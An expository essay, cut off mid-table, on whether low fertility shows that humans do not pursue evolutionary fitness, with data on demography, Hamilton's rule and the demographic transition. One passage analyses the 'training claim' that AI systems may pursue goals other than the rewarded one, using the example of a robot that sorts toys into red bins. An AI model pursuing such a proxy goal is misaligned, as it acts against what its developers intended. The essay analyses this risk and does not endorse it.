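# Below-replacement fertility as evidence about human goals

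## Fitness, motives and the claims to be judged

Below-replacement fertility is childbearing at a level too low for a generation to replace itself without migration. Geruso and Spears report in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026) that roughly two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries with fertility that low. Much of it results from ordinary decisions. For example, a healthy, well-off couple in their mid-thirties with two children, free weekends and a spare bedroom could probably have a third child, perhaps a fourth, but they talk it over and decide to stop. When Pew Research Center surveyed 3,866 US adults in October 2021, three-quarters of the parents under 50 thought it unlikely that they would have more children, according to Deseret News' *More childless U.S. adults say they'll likely never have kids, survey finds* (2021).

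The couple's decision to stop at two children might puzzle an evolutionary biologist, though it wouldn't puzzle their neighbours. All of the couple's ancestors reproduced, and natural selection shaped their bodies and brains by favouring whatever led to more descendants. If selection left people wanting descendants, the decision looks odd. It looks much less odd if selection left them wanting other things, such as sex, company and the care of the children they already have. But that raises the question of whether an intelligent creature tends to pursue what the process that shaped it favoured. Some writers on artificial intelligence base arguments on the answer.

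### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection occurs whenever members of a species differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of those inherited differences affect how many young survive to breed. Tooby and Cosmides (1992) describe the process in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, a founding text of evolutionary psychology. Random mutations alter an organism's design. Most alterations are harmful and die out, but a few raise the average rate at which the design reproduces. Over generations, the altered design replaces its rivals, and the next useful mutation builds on it. Eyes and immune systems evolved through an accumulation of such changes, without foresight at any step. A process's selection criterion is whatever it favors, whether or not anybody or anything aims at it.

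The criterion of natural selection is fitness, the contribution that a type of organism makes to later generations compared with the alternatives in its population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* gives several reasons not to equate fitness with the number of offspring. Most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a propensity, like fragility. Just as a fragile glass may never break, a very fit animal may die childless through bad luck. Having more offspring also doesn't always increase fitness. A bird that hatches too many chicks may divide the food so thinly that all of them die, while a smaller brood would have lived.

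Fitness also depends on how steadily an organism reproduces. Suppose one type of organism leaves two offspring every year and another alternates between one and three. Both average two, but over two years the steady type multiplies fourfold and the other only threefold, and the gap keeps widening. For reasons like this, the philosophers Pence and Ramsey proposed in 2013 to define an individual's fitness by the long-run growth of all the lineages that might descend from it, each weighted by its probability. On this definition, the couple's fitness depends on descendants several generations after their two children.

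Descendants are also not the only route by which genes reach later generations, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. Inclusive fitness is fitness that also counts a creature's effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. W. D. Hamilton, the biologist who introduced the idea, set the weight at one for a clone, one-half for a full sibling, one-quarter for a half-sibling and one-eighth for a cousin. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, write the inclusive fitness of an individual whose helpfulness exceeds the population's average by a small amount Δz as

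W = w̄ + (−c + br)Δz

where w̄ is average fitness, c the cost to the helper's own reproduction, b the benefit to the relative's and r their relatedness. Selection favours the extra help when br is greater than c, which is Hamilton's rule. The rule puts a price on stopping at two. If the woman in the couple forgoes one child and spends the time on her sister's family, her sister must raise more than two children whom she would not otherwise have raised, since each counts one-half. Anything less is a net loss.

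A measure of inclusive fitness must not count a child twice, so Hamilton credited each effect to the individual who causes it. If an unusually devoted grandmother makes an extra grandchild possible, she gets the credit for her help. The review *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) describes inclusive fitness as a causal property of an individual organism. Fromhage and colleagues have proposed a rival measure, "folk inclusive fitness", which adds the help that an individual receives. Wild and West reply that this measure alone does not predict the direction of selection. The dispute is about how to credit help between relatives, and it has little bearing on a couple who have fewer children.

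### What a trait is for and what its owner wants

Hunger exists because ancestors who sought food when their energy ran low left more offspring than those who did not. But someone who is hungry after skipping lunch wants a sandwich, without any thought of descendants. A change in food makes the difference between the desire and its evolutionary function visible. A drink with a calorie-free sweetener still tastes good, although it supplies none of the energy that once made a sweet tooth useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, makes the same point with chocolate in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Human taste buds suit a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but people now use them in a world of cheap sweets and advertising.

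Hunger is a proxy motive, a desire that led to reproduction in ancestral conditions. Sexual desire is another, and contraception lets people satisfy it without reproducing, much as the sweetener satisfies a craving for sugar without providing the calories. A goal, unlike a mere effect, is an outcome that a creature represents and adjusts its behaviour to bring about, even in new circumstances. Food is a goal of a hungry person, who will try a second shop if the first is shut. The existence of hunger does not establish whether fitness is anybody's goal.

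An organism that aimed at fitness would change its behavior whenever it learned of a way to leave more descendants. One that carries out evolved dispositions keeps doing what hunger, lust or affection for infants prompts, and how many descendants it leaves depends on how closely its surroundings resemble those in which the dispositions spread. Tooby and Cosmides call organisms of this second kind "adaptation-executers" and hold that all organisms, including people, are like this. The two kinds might be hard to tell apart in an ancestral setting, but people's surroundings have since changed, so modern fertility may help distinguish them.

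### Measuring fertility

Demographers have two main ways to count births, and they can give quite different results for the same women. Completed fertility is the average number of children that women born in the same years have had by the end of their reproductive lives. It is the figure that matters for descendants, but it is available late, since women born in 1990 will not turn 55 until 2045. The total fertility rate, which is available every year, is the number of children a hypothetical woman would have if, at each age, she had children at the current year's birth rate for women of that age.

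The total fertility rate, a yearly figure, misleads when women postpone births. *Why the total fertility rate doesn't necessarily tell us the number of births…* (Our World in Data, 2025) gives the example of an invented population in which every generation of women averages exactly two children. In 2023, half of the women who had planned a birth postpone it by a year, except those in their last fertile year. The total fertility rate drops to 1.1, rises to 2.9 in 2024 and then returns to 2.0, while completed fertility stays at 2.0 throughout. Similarly, many parents in Japan had a child slightly earlier or later to avoid 1966, an astrologically unlucky year. A gradual shift towards later motherhood also lowers the yearly rate, though less visibly, because younger women are waiting while older women, who started early, have already finished having children.

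The effect of timing on the yearly rate has misled people before. Bongaarts and Feeney (1998), in *On the quantum and tempo of fertility*, proposed a way to remove it and found that underlying fertility in the United States had stayed very close to two children per woman through a quarter-century of worry about low birth rates. Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng (2012), in *New Cohort Fertility Forecasts for the Developed World*, attributed much of the fall in yearly rates across rich countries to later childbearing. But postponement does not explain the whole fall. Curves from Our World in Data show that women in Sweden came to have children later and still reached about two, while women in Spain had them later and also had fewer. Geruso and Spears find that where completed fertility has fallen to a low level, it has not since recovered.

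Replacement level is the fertility at which a generation replaces itself without migration. The United Nations puts it at 2.1 children per woman. It exceeds two because some girls die before they can become mothers and because slightly more boys than girls are born. It is higher where more children die. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate about 2.20 for the world, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026).

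Most societies now below replacement got there through the demographic transition, the change from high mortality and fertility to low mortality and fertility. *Human population growth and the demographic transition* (Bongaarts, 2009) divides it into two phases. In the first, deaths fall while births stay high, and the population grows fast. In the second, births fall as well, and growth slows. The transition usually takes more than a century, and it began in the nineteenth century in the countries that are now rich.

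Replacement level concerns population size, not individual fitness. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, point out that selection depends on relative fitness, an individual's fitness scaled to that of everyone else. Other things being equal, a couple with two children does better than average where the average is 1.4 and far worse where it is six. A population can therefore fall below replacement while selection among its members continues as before. Judging whether the couple maximized their fitness requires comparing the descendants they left with the most they could have left, rather than with the average or the replacement level of 2.1.

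### Four claims

Writers who cite low fertility as evidence about human goals tend to conflate several conclusions. Four are worth distinguishing, and each goes further beyond what birth records show than the one before it.

1. The behaviour claim: people do not act so as to maximize fitness.
2. The goal claim: people do not have fitness as a goal.
3. The intelligence claim: greater intelligence does not by itself make a creature adopt the selection criterion as its goal.
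4. The training claim: AI systems may likewise fail to adopt what their training rewards as their goal.

The couple's decision is limited support for the behaviour claim, because it tells us only how many children they had. Better support would be records over several generations showing that people who had fewer children than they could have raised ended up with fewer great-grandchildren, even after counting the help they gave relatives. The claim would be weaker if small families left more descendants in the end, as with the smaller brood of chicks, or if most people who stop at two could not have raised a third. Stulp and colleagues argue that evolutionary psychologists who take it for granted that modern behaviour is maladaptive are making an assumption unless they measure fitness. They seem right, and researchers can test the assumption.

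Even if the behaviour claim is true, people might still have fitness as a goal. Our couple might want as many great-grandchildren as possible but stop at two children because they wrongly believe that two expensively educated children will give them more great-grandchildren than four would. Nor does maximizing fitness show that a creature has fitness as a goal, since its appetites could happen to produce the right behaviour even if it had no notion of descendants.

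The goal claim therefore depends on what people do when they know of a way to have more descendants and can afford it. Refusing an opportunity that requires great sacrifice shows little, because fitness might be one goal among several that the others outweigh on that occasion. Refusing one that is safe and takes little money or effort is much stronger evidence. The goal claim would be weakened if many people took up such opportunities on learning of them and kept switching to better ones as circumstances changed. Heavy spending on a genetically related child is harder to interpret. It suggests that genetic connection matters to the parents, but someone may badly want one such child without wanting ten.

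There is also a theoretical argument for the goal claim. Tooby and Cosmides hold that a goal such as "maximize your fitness" or "have as many offspring as possible" is probably impossible to build into any computational system, and they name Richard Alexander and Paul Turke among those who see the matter somewhat differently. As stated, the argument is too strong, because a person can plan to have as many children as possible, even though nobody can work out which action today will do most for their genes in the long run. Stulp and colleagues make the more modest claim that people use foresight but do not look five generations ahead when they decide about children, and could not do so accurately. That version allows for someone to want many descendants and pursue that goal roughly, so how people actually behave still matters.

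Even if the goal claim is true, it does not establish the intelligence claim. A six-year-old who brushes only because a parent insists does not have healthy teeth as a goal, but may well have it at sixteen, with a better understanding of decay. Perhaps people are like that child, and more intelligent creatures would adopt fitness as a goal. The natural test is whether people who reason better, or who understand evolution better, want descendants more than others in similar circumstances do. If they do, that would cast serious doubt on the intelligence claim. If they don't, the claim gains only some support, because all humans share much the same evolved motives and the range of human ability is small compared with the range of possible minds. The claim is also about what intelligence does "by itself". A clever man who already wants a hundred children will find more ways to have them, but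 this would not show that his intelligence gave him the wish.

The training claim needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose a developer rewards a household robot for putting toys in a box. Every box in training is red, and in a new house the robot puts the toys in a red bin. The developer notices and retrains it with boxes of many colours, and it then puts the toys in the box. Intelligence alone did not give the robot the right goal, which is consistent with the intelligence claim, but the robot acquired that goal because the developer checked its behaviour and corrected it. Natural selection involved no such checking. Evidence for the training claim would have to come from AI systems that pursue something other than the rewarded outcome once conditions change, and evidence against it from training methods that reliably prevent this. Birth records can provide a precedent, whose value depends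 on how closely training resembles natural selection.

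## How many descendants could a person who wanted them have?

The couple with two children and a spare bedroom should be compared with the best option actually open to them. They have far fewer children than the most any human being has ever had, but that tells us very little, because the woman is in her mid-thirties with perhaps ten fertile years left, and both of them have jobs and two children to look after. Their best option is whichever use of their health, money, knowledge and remaining years would add most to later generations, after subtracting what it takes from the children they already have.

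The number depends a lot on the person's age. A 35-year-old with two children could mainly add a third and perhaps a fourth, but at 21 the same person could have started early and had a much larger family. Both ages matter for the claim about human goals, because someone who had wanted descendants all along would probably have lived differently from the start.

### Births without birth control

Demographers estimate how many children women can bear by studying populations that do not limit births. Louis Henry, a French demographer, coined the term "natural fertility" for childbearing whose timing and amount do not depend on the parents' preferences. *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* (Ciganda and Todd, 2024) compares three such populations. Women among the Hutterites, an Anabaptist community in North America that opposes contraception, averaged 10.8 children. Women in eighteenth-century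 Quebec averaged 7.7, and women in rural France at around the same time averaged 5.7. These averages cover only marriages in which both spouses were alive when the woman reached 50, so they overstate how many children a typical girl could expect to have.

The differences come from the monthly chance of conceiving, the length of the infertile period after each birth, and the age at marriage. The monthly chance peaks somewhere between 0.15 and 0.30. At one in four, conception takes four months on average. Adding nine months of pregnancy and eight infertile months puts births 21 months apart, which allows about eleven between the ages of 20 and 40. Breastfeeding prolongs the infertile period, and if it lasted sixteen months, the total would fall to about eight births. Marrying late also reduces the total. The French women married at nearly 26 on average and the Hutterites at under 21, and five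 years is enough time for roughly three births.

Twins offer a way to test whether these couples had a target number of children in mind. Parents who want five children can make up for twins at the first birth by stopping one pregnancy sooner, but they can't do much about twins at the last. *Twins Support the Absence of Parity-Dependent Fertility Control in Pretransition Populations* found that in historical French, English and Quebec records, early twins enlarged the final family as much as late ones did, as one would expect of couples without a target.

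The Hutterites were unusual even among people without contraception. According to *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, women averaged four to six children before the demographic transition, mainly because breastfeeding spaced out births. Among the ten small-scale societies in *Human uniqueness?* (Davison and Gurven 2021), the Tsimane of Bolivia had the highest total fertility rate, at 9.2. But only about a third of people in the hunter-gatherer societies, and half in the others, lived to the end of their reproductive years.

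The Amish are a better guide to what our couple could have done, because they live in the present-day United States, use modern health care and take part in the market economy. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) estimates their fertility from a national survey and, separately, from the directories that Amish communities print. Both sources gave a total fertility rate of just over six, compared with about 1.66 nationally. The strictest group the survey could identify was families on farms without telephones. At that group's current rates, a woman married throughout her fertile years would have about eleven children, although the sample is small.

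Six children are therefore feasible in a rich country, at least for people who marry young, skip college and live among others doing the same. Our couple could probably have had five or six if they had started at 22 and accepted a very different life. By 35, a total of four is more realistic.

### Why the ceiling is higher for men

Pregnancy and its aftermath limit how many children a woman can have, however many partners she has, but a man can have more children by having them with more women. A few rulers have done so with very many women. The usual example is Moulay Ismail, emperor of Morocco from 1672 to 1727. A French diplomat reported in 1704 that he had 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines. Starting from that report and allowing for daughters, Oberzaucher and Grammer (2014), in *The Case of Moulay Ismael*, estimate that he had 1,171 children in 32 years.

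A simulation of the harem placed each woman at some point in her cycle and included miscarriages, child deaths and the emperor's ageing sperm. To father 1,171 children, he would have needed to have sex between 0.83 and 1.63 times a day for 32 years, depending on which of three models of conception was used. At once a day, only one of the models reached 1,171, and that model rests partly on a contested idea that rare intercourse can trigger ovulation. The number is therefore possible, but this doesn't show that the diplomat counted correctly. The diplomat also wrote that midwives suffocated the concubines' daughters at birth. If so, the emperor had not many more than 600 living children. Fath-Ali Shah of Iran reportedly had 260 children, but according to *The offspring sex ratio at birth*, 159 of them died before he did.

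A harem raises one man's number of children without raising the average for men. Every child has one mother and one father, so where there are as many men as women, both sexes have the same average number of children. If one man has 500 women to himself, 499 other men have no partner. *A demographic model for sex ratio evolution* recounts the biologist R. A. Fisher's version of this point, which is that the men of a generation contribute as much in total to long-run ancestry as the women do. A faithful husband can have only as many children as his wife can. Sperm donation now lets ordinary men exceed that limit without a harem.

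### Which descendants to count

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, held that a definition of fitness should count adult offspring. The number of children who reach adulthood can be much smaller than the number born. *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing* studies a historical population in which 65% of children lived to 15, so parents needed about twelve births to raise eight children. Parents in a rich country today need little more than eight. A couple's decision today should be judged by the survival rate they could expect when they made it, not the historical rate, and losing a child in a car crash later does not make that decision worse.

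The number of grandchildren a person has is a better guide to their later genetic contribution than the number of children. Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023), in *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, used church records from two Swiss parishes to follow 2,230 people born between the late sixteenth and early eighteenth centuries, and estimated what share of the local gene pool in 1990 came from each. The number of children someone had explained 28% of the variation in those shares. Counting only children who reached adulthood raised this to 32%, a difference too small to be sure of, while counting grandchildren raised it to 57%. But a count of grandchildren also depends on what the person's children did, which makes it harder to judge the person's own choices.

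Luck also plays a large part over ten generations. Of the people whose contributions Young and colleagues estimated, 73% made none to the parishes of 1990. Some of their lines presumably continued elsewhere, since emigration accounted for much of the loss. Still, we can infer little from one family's fate about whether its behaviour tends to produce descendants.

### Relative fitness and heritable variants

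Suppose a million couples average two surviving children, and one of them raises eight. Each couple starts with a millionth of the gene pool. The eight children make up four-millionths of the next generation, so their parents' relative fitness is 8/2, or 4.

The couple's share of the gene pool then depends on how many children their own children have. If each has two, with spouses from other families, there will be sixteen grandchildren, but each gets only half its genes from the original couple, so the couple's share stays at four-millionths. If every descendant also raises eight, the couple's original share is multiplied by 4ⁿ after n generations. By the fifth generation, 32,768 descendants carry about a thousandth of the gene pool. By the tenth, the formula gives the couple more than the entire pool, which is impossible. The formula fails because, well before then, their descendants would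 be marrying one another and raising the population's average family size.

The difference persists only if the children inherit whatever caused it. A couple who had eight children because a rich uncle paid for them pass on no tendency towards large families unless their children also inherit the uncle's money. The couple's genes, including the many that have nothing to do with fertility, left extra copies by luck. According to *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications*, a gene spreads by selection only if it leaves more copies than an alternative version of the same gene.

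Having more copies of one's DNA is different from having more descendants. Someone could grow tonnes of a man's skin cells in a laboratory and produce far more copies of his DNA than his children contain, but nobody would inherit anything from those cells. Human red blood cells lose their DNA as they mature, and this doesn't reduce people's fitness. A person who wanted as many DNA molecules as possible would therefore not have fitness as a goal.

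### Relatives and the timing of births

By Hamilton's rule, the woman breaks even on giving up a third child if her sister raises two extra children as a result. Any gene variant she carries has a one-half chance of being in each of her children and a one-quarter chance of being in each of her sister's, and 2 × ¼ = 1 × ½. She would need to make four extra children possible for a half-sister, and eight for a cousin. Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, describes an animal that would sacrifice its life for more than two brothers "but not for less".

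Relatedness in the rule measures genetic similarity beyond the population's average, so helping a stranger does not count, even though all people share nearly all their DNA. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (Levin and Grafen, 2019) sets relatedness at zero for a randomly chosen member of the population. Helping such a person adds genes in roughly their existing proportions, so each gene's share stays about the same. The simple sum also assumes that the effects of different people's help add up. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) derives more complicated rules for cases in which they do not.

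In practice, helping a sister's family does little to make up for the couple having fewer children of their own. Paying for a nephew's piano lessons adds to the number of their relatives in later generations only if he has more children because of the lessons, and few women in rich countries would have two more children if a sister helped them.

Timing matters as well. Fisher defined a person's reproductive value as how much people of that age will, on average, contribute to the ancestry of future generations. In its usual form, up to a choice of scale,

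v(x) = Σ (l_t / l_x) · m_t · λ^−(t−x), summed over all ages t from x onwards,

where l_t / l_x is the chance that someone aged x lives to age t, m_t is the number of births expected at age t, and λ is the factor by which the population grows each year. Where many infants die, a girl of 15 has a higher value than a newborn, because she has survived the dangerous years and has all her childbearing ahead of her. A woman of 55 has a value of zero on this formula, though she can still raise her inclusive fitness by helping her grandchildren.

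The last term adjusts for population growth. If the population grows by 2% a year, a child born in 25 years counts for only 0.61 of a child born now, because it is a smaller share of a larger population. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, the later child counts for 1.29. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* points out that Fisher's verbal definition has no such adjustment, so it agrees with the formula only when the population is constant. For a couple in a country with a fairly stable population, the adjustment is small, and the main risk in waiting is that the woman may no longer be able to conceive.

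### How many children would be best?

The largest possible number of births is not always the number that maximizes fitness, and Moulay Ismail's harem shows one way the two can differ. In the simulations, his number of children stopped rising at somewhere between 65 and 110 women, so several hundred more would have added expense but no children. Oberzaucher and Grammer suggest that he may have kept the extra women partly to deprive other men of them.

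In an ordinary family, children share their parents' time and money, so having more children can reduce how many each of them goes on to have. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each child can expect to have 2.4 children, minus 0.2 for every child in the family. Two children would then have two each, making four grandchildren. Six would have 1.2 each, making 7.2, the highest total for any family size. Ten would have only 0.4 each, making four, the same as for a couple with two children.

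The opposite mistake is to assume that whatever number of children people have must be the best one. In the example, raising the penalty from 0.2 to 0.6 makes two children the best number, and other penalties would make it one or five. Human behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects survival and reproduction, often begin by assuming that little prevents people from finding the fitness-maximizing option. Stulp and colleagues call this the "phenotypic gambit", and it is a sensible way to generate predictions. But a researcher who sees that people have two children and then picks the penalty that makes two the best number hasn't tested the assumption. The penalty has to be estimated from separate evidence, such as records of how many grandchildren and great-grandchildren small and large families actually had.

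Having three children instead of two would give our couple fewer grandchildren only if it cut the number of children each child goes on to have by more than a third.

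## How far fertility has fallen

The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) puts the world's total fertility rate in 2024 at 2.2 children per woman, down from 4.8 in 1970 and 3.3 in 1990. The rate is below 2.1 in 131 of the 237 countries and territories the report covers, and those 131 are home to 68% of the world's people.

The United Nations expects the world fertility rate to fall to 2.1 in 2050. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity is probably below replacement already, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Part of the disagreement is about the replacement level, which they estimate at 2.20 for the whole world, roughly the current rate. But official forecasts have also run high. In 2013 the United Nations projected a rate of 2.4 for 2024.

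### The latest national figures

South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 in 2023, the lowest in the world (The Star, *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again*, 2026). It has since recovered a little. The statistics ministry's final figures for 2025 were 0.80 nationally and 0.63 in Seoul (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026). The ministry reported 0.9 for the third quarter of 2026 (The Korea Times, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record*, 2026).

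The table below gives United Nations projections for Japan, Italy, the United States and India in 2026, which the bank MUFG (2026) tabulated. Such projections can miss in either direction. The same series puts South Korea at 0.76 in 2026, which now looks too low, and China at 1.03, which may be too high. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reports an estimate below 1.0 for China in 2025. Global Times' *Nine provincial-level regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025* (2026) reports that China's births fell from 9.54 million to 7.92 million in one year. At the high end, Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) gives about six births per woman for Chad, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

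| Country | Total fertility rate | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.80 | 2025 | The Korea Times |
| China | below 1.0 | 2025 | BOFIT |
| Italy | 1.22 | 2026 (projected) | MUFG |
| Japan | 1.23 | 2026 (projected) | MUFG |
| United States | 1.62 | 2026 (projected) | MUFG |
| India | 1.93 | 2026 (projected) | MUFG |
| DR Congo | about 6 | recent UN estimate | Global Issues |

The European Union's fertility rate was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001 (The Brussels Times, *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge*, 2026). The US birth rate is also at a record low, and it would have fallen further if women over 30 were not having more children than before (Mann, *U.S. birth rate drops to record low*, 2026).

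### The demographic transition in Finland

Finnish church records show the transition family by family. In *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, Liu, Rotkirch and Lummaa (2012) followed 1,947 mothers from three parishes who had their first child between 1880 and 1979. The table shows five of the ten decades. Its fourth column is the product of the second and third.

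| Decade of first birth | Births per mother | Children surviving to 15 | Surviving children per mother | Children who became parents, per mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880s | 5.3 | 73% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1910s | 4.5 | 85% | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 1930s | 3.2 | 93% | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 1950s | 2.4 | 99% | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 1970s | 2.1 | 99% | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Between the 1880s and the 1910s, births per mother fell by less than one, but a larger share of children survived, so parents raised nearly as many as before. After that, births fell much faster than survival could rise. *Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition* (Chapman and Lummaa, 2024) places the transition between 1871 and 1910, but in these parishes most of the fall in family size came later.

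Mothers had smaller families because they stopped having children at a younger age. In both the 1880s and the 1970s, they had their first child at about 26 and left a little over two years between births. But their average age at the last birth fell from 38 to 30.

The last column is the most surprising, because the number of children who became parents hardly changed. Only 37% of the children in the first group became parents, compared with 96% in the last. The 96% is probably too high, because people can be counted as parents once they have a child but can't be counted as childless until their fertile years are over. Many of the youngest generation were still in their thirties when the study appeared. Also, only a third of the families had complete records of who became a parent.

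Liu and colleagues suggest that mothers were guarding against the risk of raising no child to adulthood. If each child independently has a 73% chance of surviving, a mother of one has a 27% risk of losing her only child, and a mother of three has a 2% risk of losing all of them. At 99% survival, a mother of one has a 1% risk. This would explain why births fell after survival improved, but not why mothers in the 1880s had five children rather than three. Wanting at least one surviving child is also a much more modest goal than wanting as many descendants as possible.

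Other countries went through the same sequence at different times and speeds. According to the United Nations, the decline in much of Latin America and East Asia began only in the second half of the twentieth century and went much faster than it had in Europe and North America. In both Nepal and Bhutan, fertility has fallen by more than three births per woman in the past thirty years. Fertility has now begun to fall in every country.

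### The baby boom and other exceptions

The best-known interruption to the fall was the baby boom after the Second World War. The total fertility rate in the United States rose from a little over two in the mid-1930s to nearly 3.8 in 1957, then dropped below 1.8 by 1976. Earlier childbearing exaggerated the peak, but women also had more children over their lifetimes, and those born in the early 1930s had about three on average. About a tenth of American women born in the mid-1930s remained childless, compared with around a fifth of those born in the first decade of the century.

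In the three Finnish parishes, by contrast, mothers who had their first child in the 1960s were five years younger at that birth than those who had theirs in the 1940s, but they had slightly fewer children overall.

Some prosperous populations have never fallen below replacement. Israel was the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still above it in 2019, with about three children per woman, partly because of its very religious families. MUFG lists Saudi Arabia at 2.27. Kazakhstan did fall below 2.1 between 1996 and 2003, but then climbed back above 3.0, according to the United Nations. These cases count against the idea that modern life always pushes fertility below two. They are weaker evidence that people maximize their descendants, since even at the height of the baby boom American women had fewer than four children each, well short of the six that Amish families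 have today.

### Later births and fewer births

Today's low yearly fertility rates may rise once women stop postponing births, though it is unclear by how much. In Czechia the yearly rate fell from 1.9 births per woman in 1970 to about 1.1 in 1999, then recovered to 1.8 by 2021. Completed fertility changed far less. The United Nations expects Czech women born in 1984, who have nearly finished having children, to average almost 1.7 children, far more than the 1999 rate suggested.

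Elsewhere, a large shortfall remains after allowing for timing. Japanese women born in 1935 had slightly more than two children on average, while those born in 1984 will have about 1.5. Spanish women born in 1984 will have 1.4, and Swedish women born that year will have nearly 1.9. The United Nations projects only a little over 1.5 for Swedish women born after 2000, but this figure is much less certain than the others because it depends on births that are still decades away.

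A rough calculation shows what postponement can explain in South Korea. Bongaarts and Feeney's correction divides the yearly rate by one minus the number of years by which the average age at birth rises each year. In 2025 that age rose by 0.2 years, to 33.8, so the corrected rate is

0.80 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.0

Strictly, the correction treats first, second and later births separately. Doing so would make little difference here, because the age at first birth has also risen by about 0.2 years per year. Financial News' *250,000 babies born last year, the highest in four years* (2026) reports that South Korean women now have their first child 4.1 years later than in 2005. Postponement therefore lowers the measured fertility rate by something like a fifth of a child per woman, and the corrected rate is still less than half the replacement level.

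The same caution applies to the recent recovery. KIHASA, a South Korean research institute, reports that the increase in 2024 may partly reflect couples catching up on marriages and births put off during the pandemic. If so, some of the increase will fade. The ministry also attributes the increase to a larger population of people in their thirties, but that raises the number of births without raising the total fertility rate.

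### Childless women and small families

Average fertility is the share of women who become mothers multiplied by the average number of children per mother. The Finnish study covers only mothers, so the fall it reports, from 5.3 to 2.1 children per mother, is entirely a fall in family size. If a fifth of women had no children and the rest had 2.1 each, the average for all women would be about 1.7.

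At South Korea's 2025 fertility rate of 0.80 children per woman, a fifth of women would never have children even if every mother had only one. If mothers averaged 1.5 children, nearly half of women would be childless.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life lowers fertility by making a third child expensive and childlessness easy. Because children come in whole numbers, fairly small changes in these incentives could have large effects. For example, if 10 of 100 women have no children, 10 have one, 40 have two and 40 have three, they average 2.1. If half the mothers of three had stopped at two and the mothers of one had remained childless, the average would be 1.8, although 70 of the women would have as many children as before.

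Small families and childlessness both lower average fertility, but they differ as evidence about goals. Parents who stop at two might still be trying to have more grandchildren than a larger family would give them, whereas someone who chooses to have no children can add to later generations only by helping relatives. But many childless people did not choose to be childless, and may have been infertile or met a partner too late.

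### Successive generations at 0.8 and 1.6

Suppose a generation has 1,000 people, half of them women, and that everyone survives to adulthood and nobody migrates. If F is the number of children per woman, each generation is F/2 times the size of the one before, so the nth generation after the first has 1,000 × (F/2)ⁿ people.

At a fertility rate of 1.6 children per woman, close to the American rate, a generation of 1,000 people is followed by generations of 800, 640, 512 and about 410. At 0.8, South Korea's rate in 2025, the next four generations number 400, 160, 64 and about 26. The first rate is only twice the second, but after perhaps 120 years it produces a fourth generation about sixteen times as large.

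The total population starts to shrink much later than the generations do, because several generations are alive at once and large numbers of young adults are still having children. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and attributes 79% of the growth up to 2054 to today's youthful age structure. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak in 2056, according to IntelliNews.

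### What a falling average leaves open

Some of the fall from five children to two only offset lower mortality, so the whole fall cannot be taken as proof of the behaviour claim, that people do not act so as to maximize fitness. Births per mother in the Finnish parishes fell by 60% between the 1880s and the 1970s, while surviving children fell by 46%. The drop in surviving children is the part that needs explaining, and it is still large.

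Total population is no better as a test of whether people are maximizing their descendants. Much of the world's population growth comes from the large number of young adults born when fertility was higher. A shrinking population wouldn't show that people aren't maximizing their descendants, because selection acts on differences between people.

Those differences can be much larger in one population than in another with the same average. Suppose that in one town 80 of every 100 couples have two children and 20 have none, while in another 40 have four and 60 have none. Both towns average 1.6 children per couple. In the first, couples with two children contribute a quarter more than average to the next generation. In the second, couples with four contribute two and a half times the average, so any heritable traits that led them to have four will spread much faster.

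Women in rich countries average far fewer children than they could have had. Some of that gap is presumably due to choice, and some to infertility, lack of money or lack of a partner, but birth records alone don't show whether a woman who had one child wanted one or three.

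## Contraception and the number of children people want

One familiar explanation of small families is that people did not need to evolve a desire for descendants, because the desire for sex produced babies and affection for the babies kept them alive. On this account, births fell when contraception let people have sex without having babies, much as calorie-free sweetener lets them enjoy sweetness without the calories.

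Most of the evidence, though not all of it, goes against the idea that contraceptives alone explain the fall in births. If they did, births should not have fallen much before people had good contraceptives. Births should also fall wherever contraceptives become free, more or less regardless of how many children people want, and return to roughly the old level wherever a government takes contraceptives away.

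### How contraception lowers births

Income, schooling and religion can affect births only by way of more direct causes, such as whether a woman has a partner. Bongaarts (2015), in *Modeling the fertility impact of the proximate determinants*, works with four direct causes: sexual partnership, contraception, abortion, and the infertile months after a birth, which breastfeeding prolongs. Each gets an index between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it prevents no births and 0.5 means that it halves them. The total fertility rate is then

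TFR = C_m × C_c × C_i × C_a × TF

where the four indices stand, in order, for partnership, contraception, infertile months and abortion. TF is the number of births women would average if none of the four held births down, typically about 15.

| | Burkina Faso, 2010 | Colombia, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Contraception | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Infertile months after birth | 0.55 | 0.72 |
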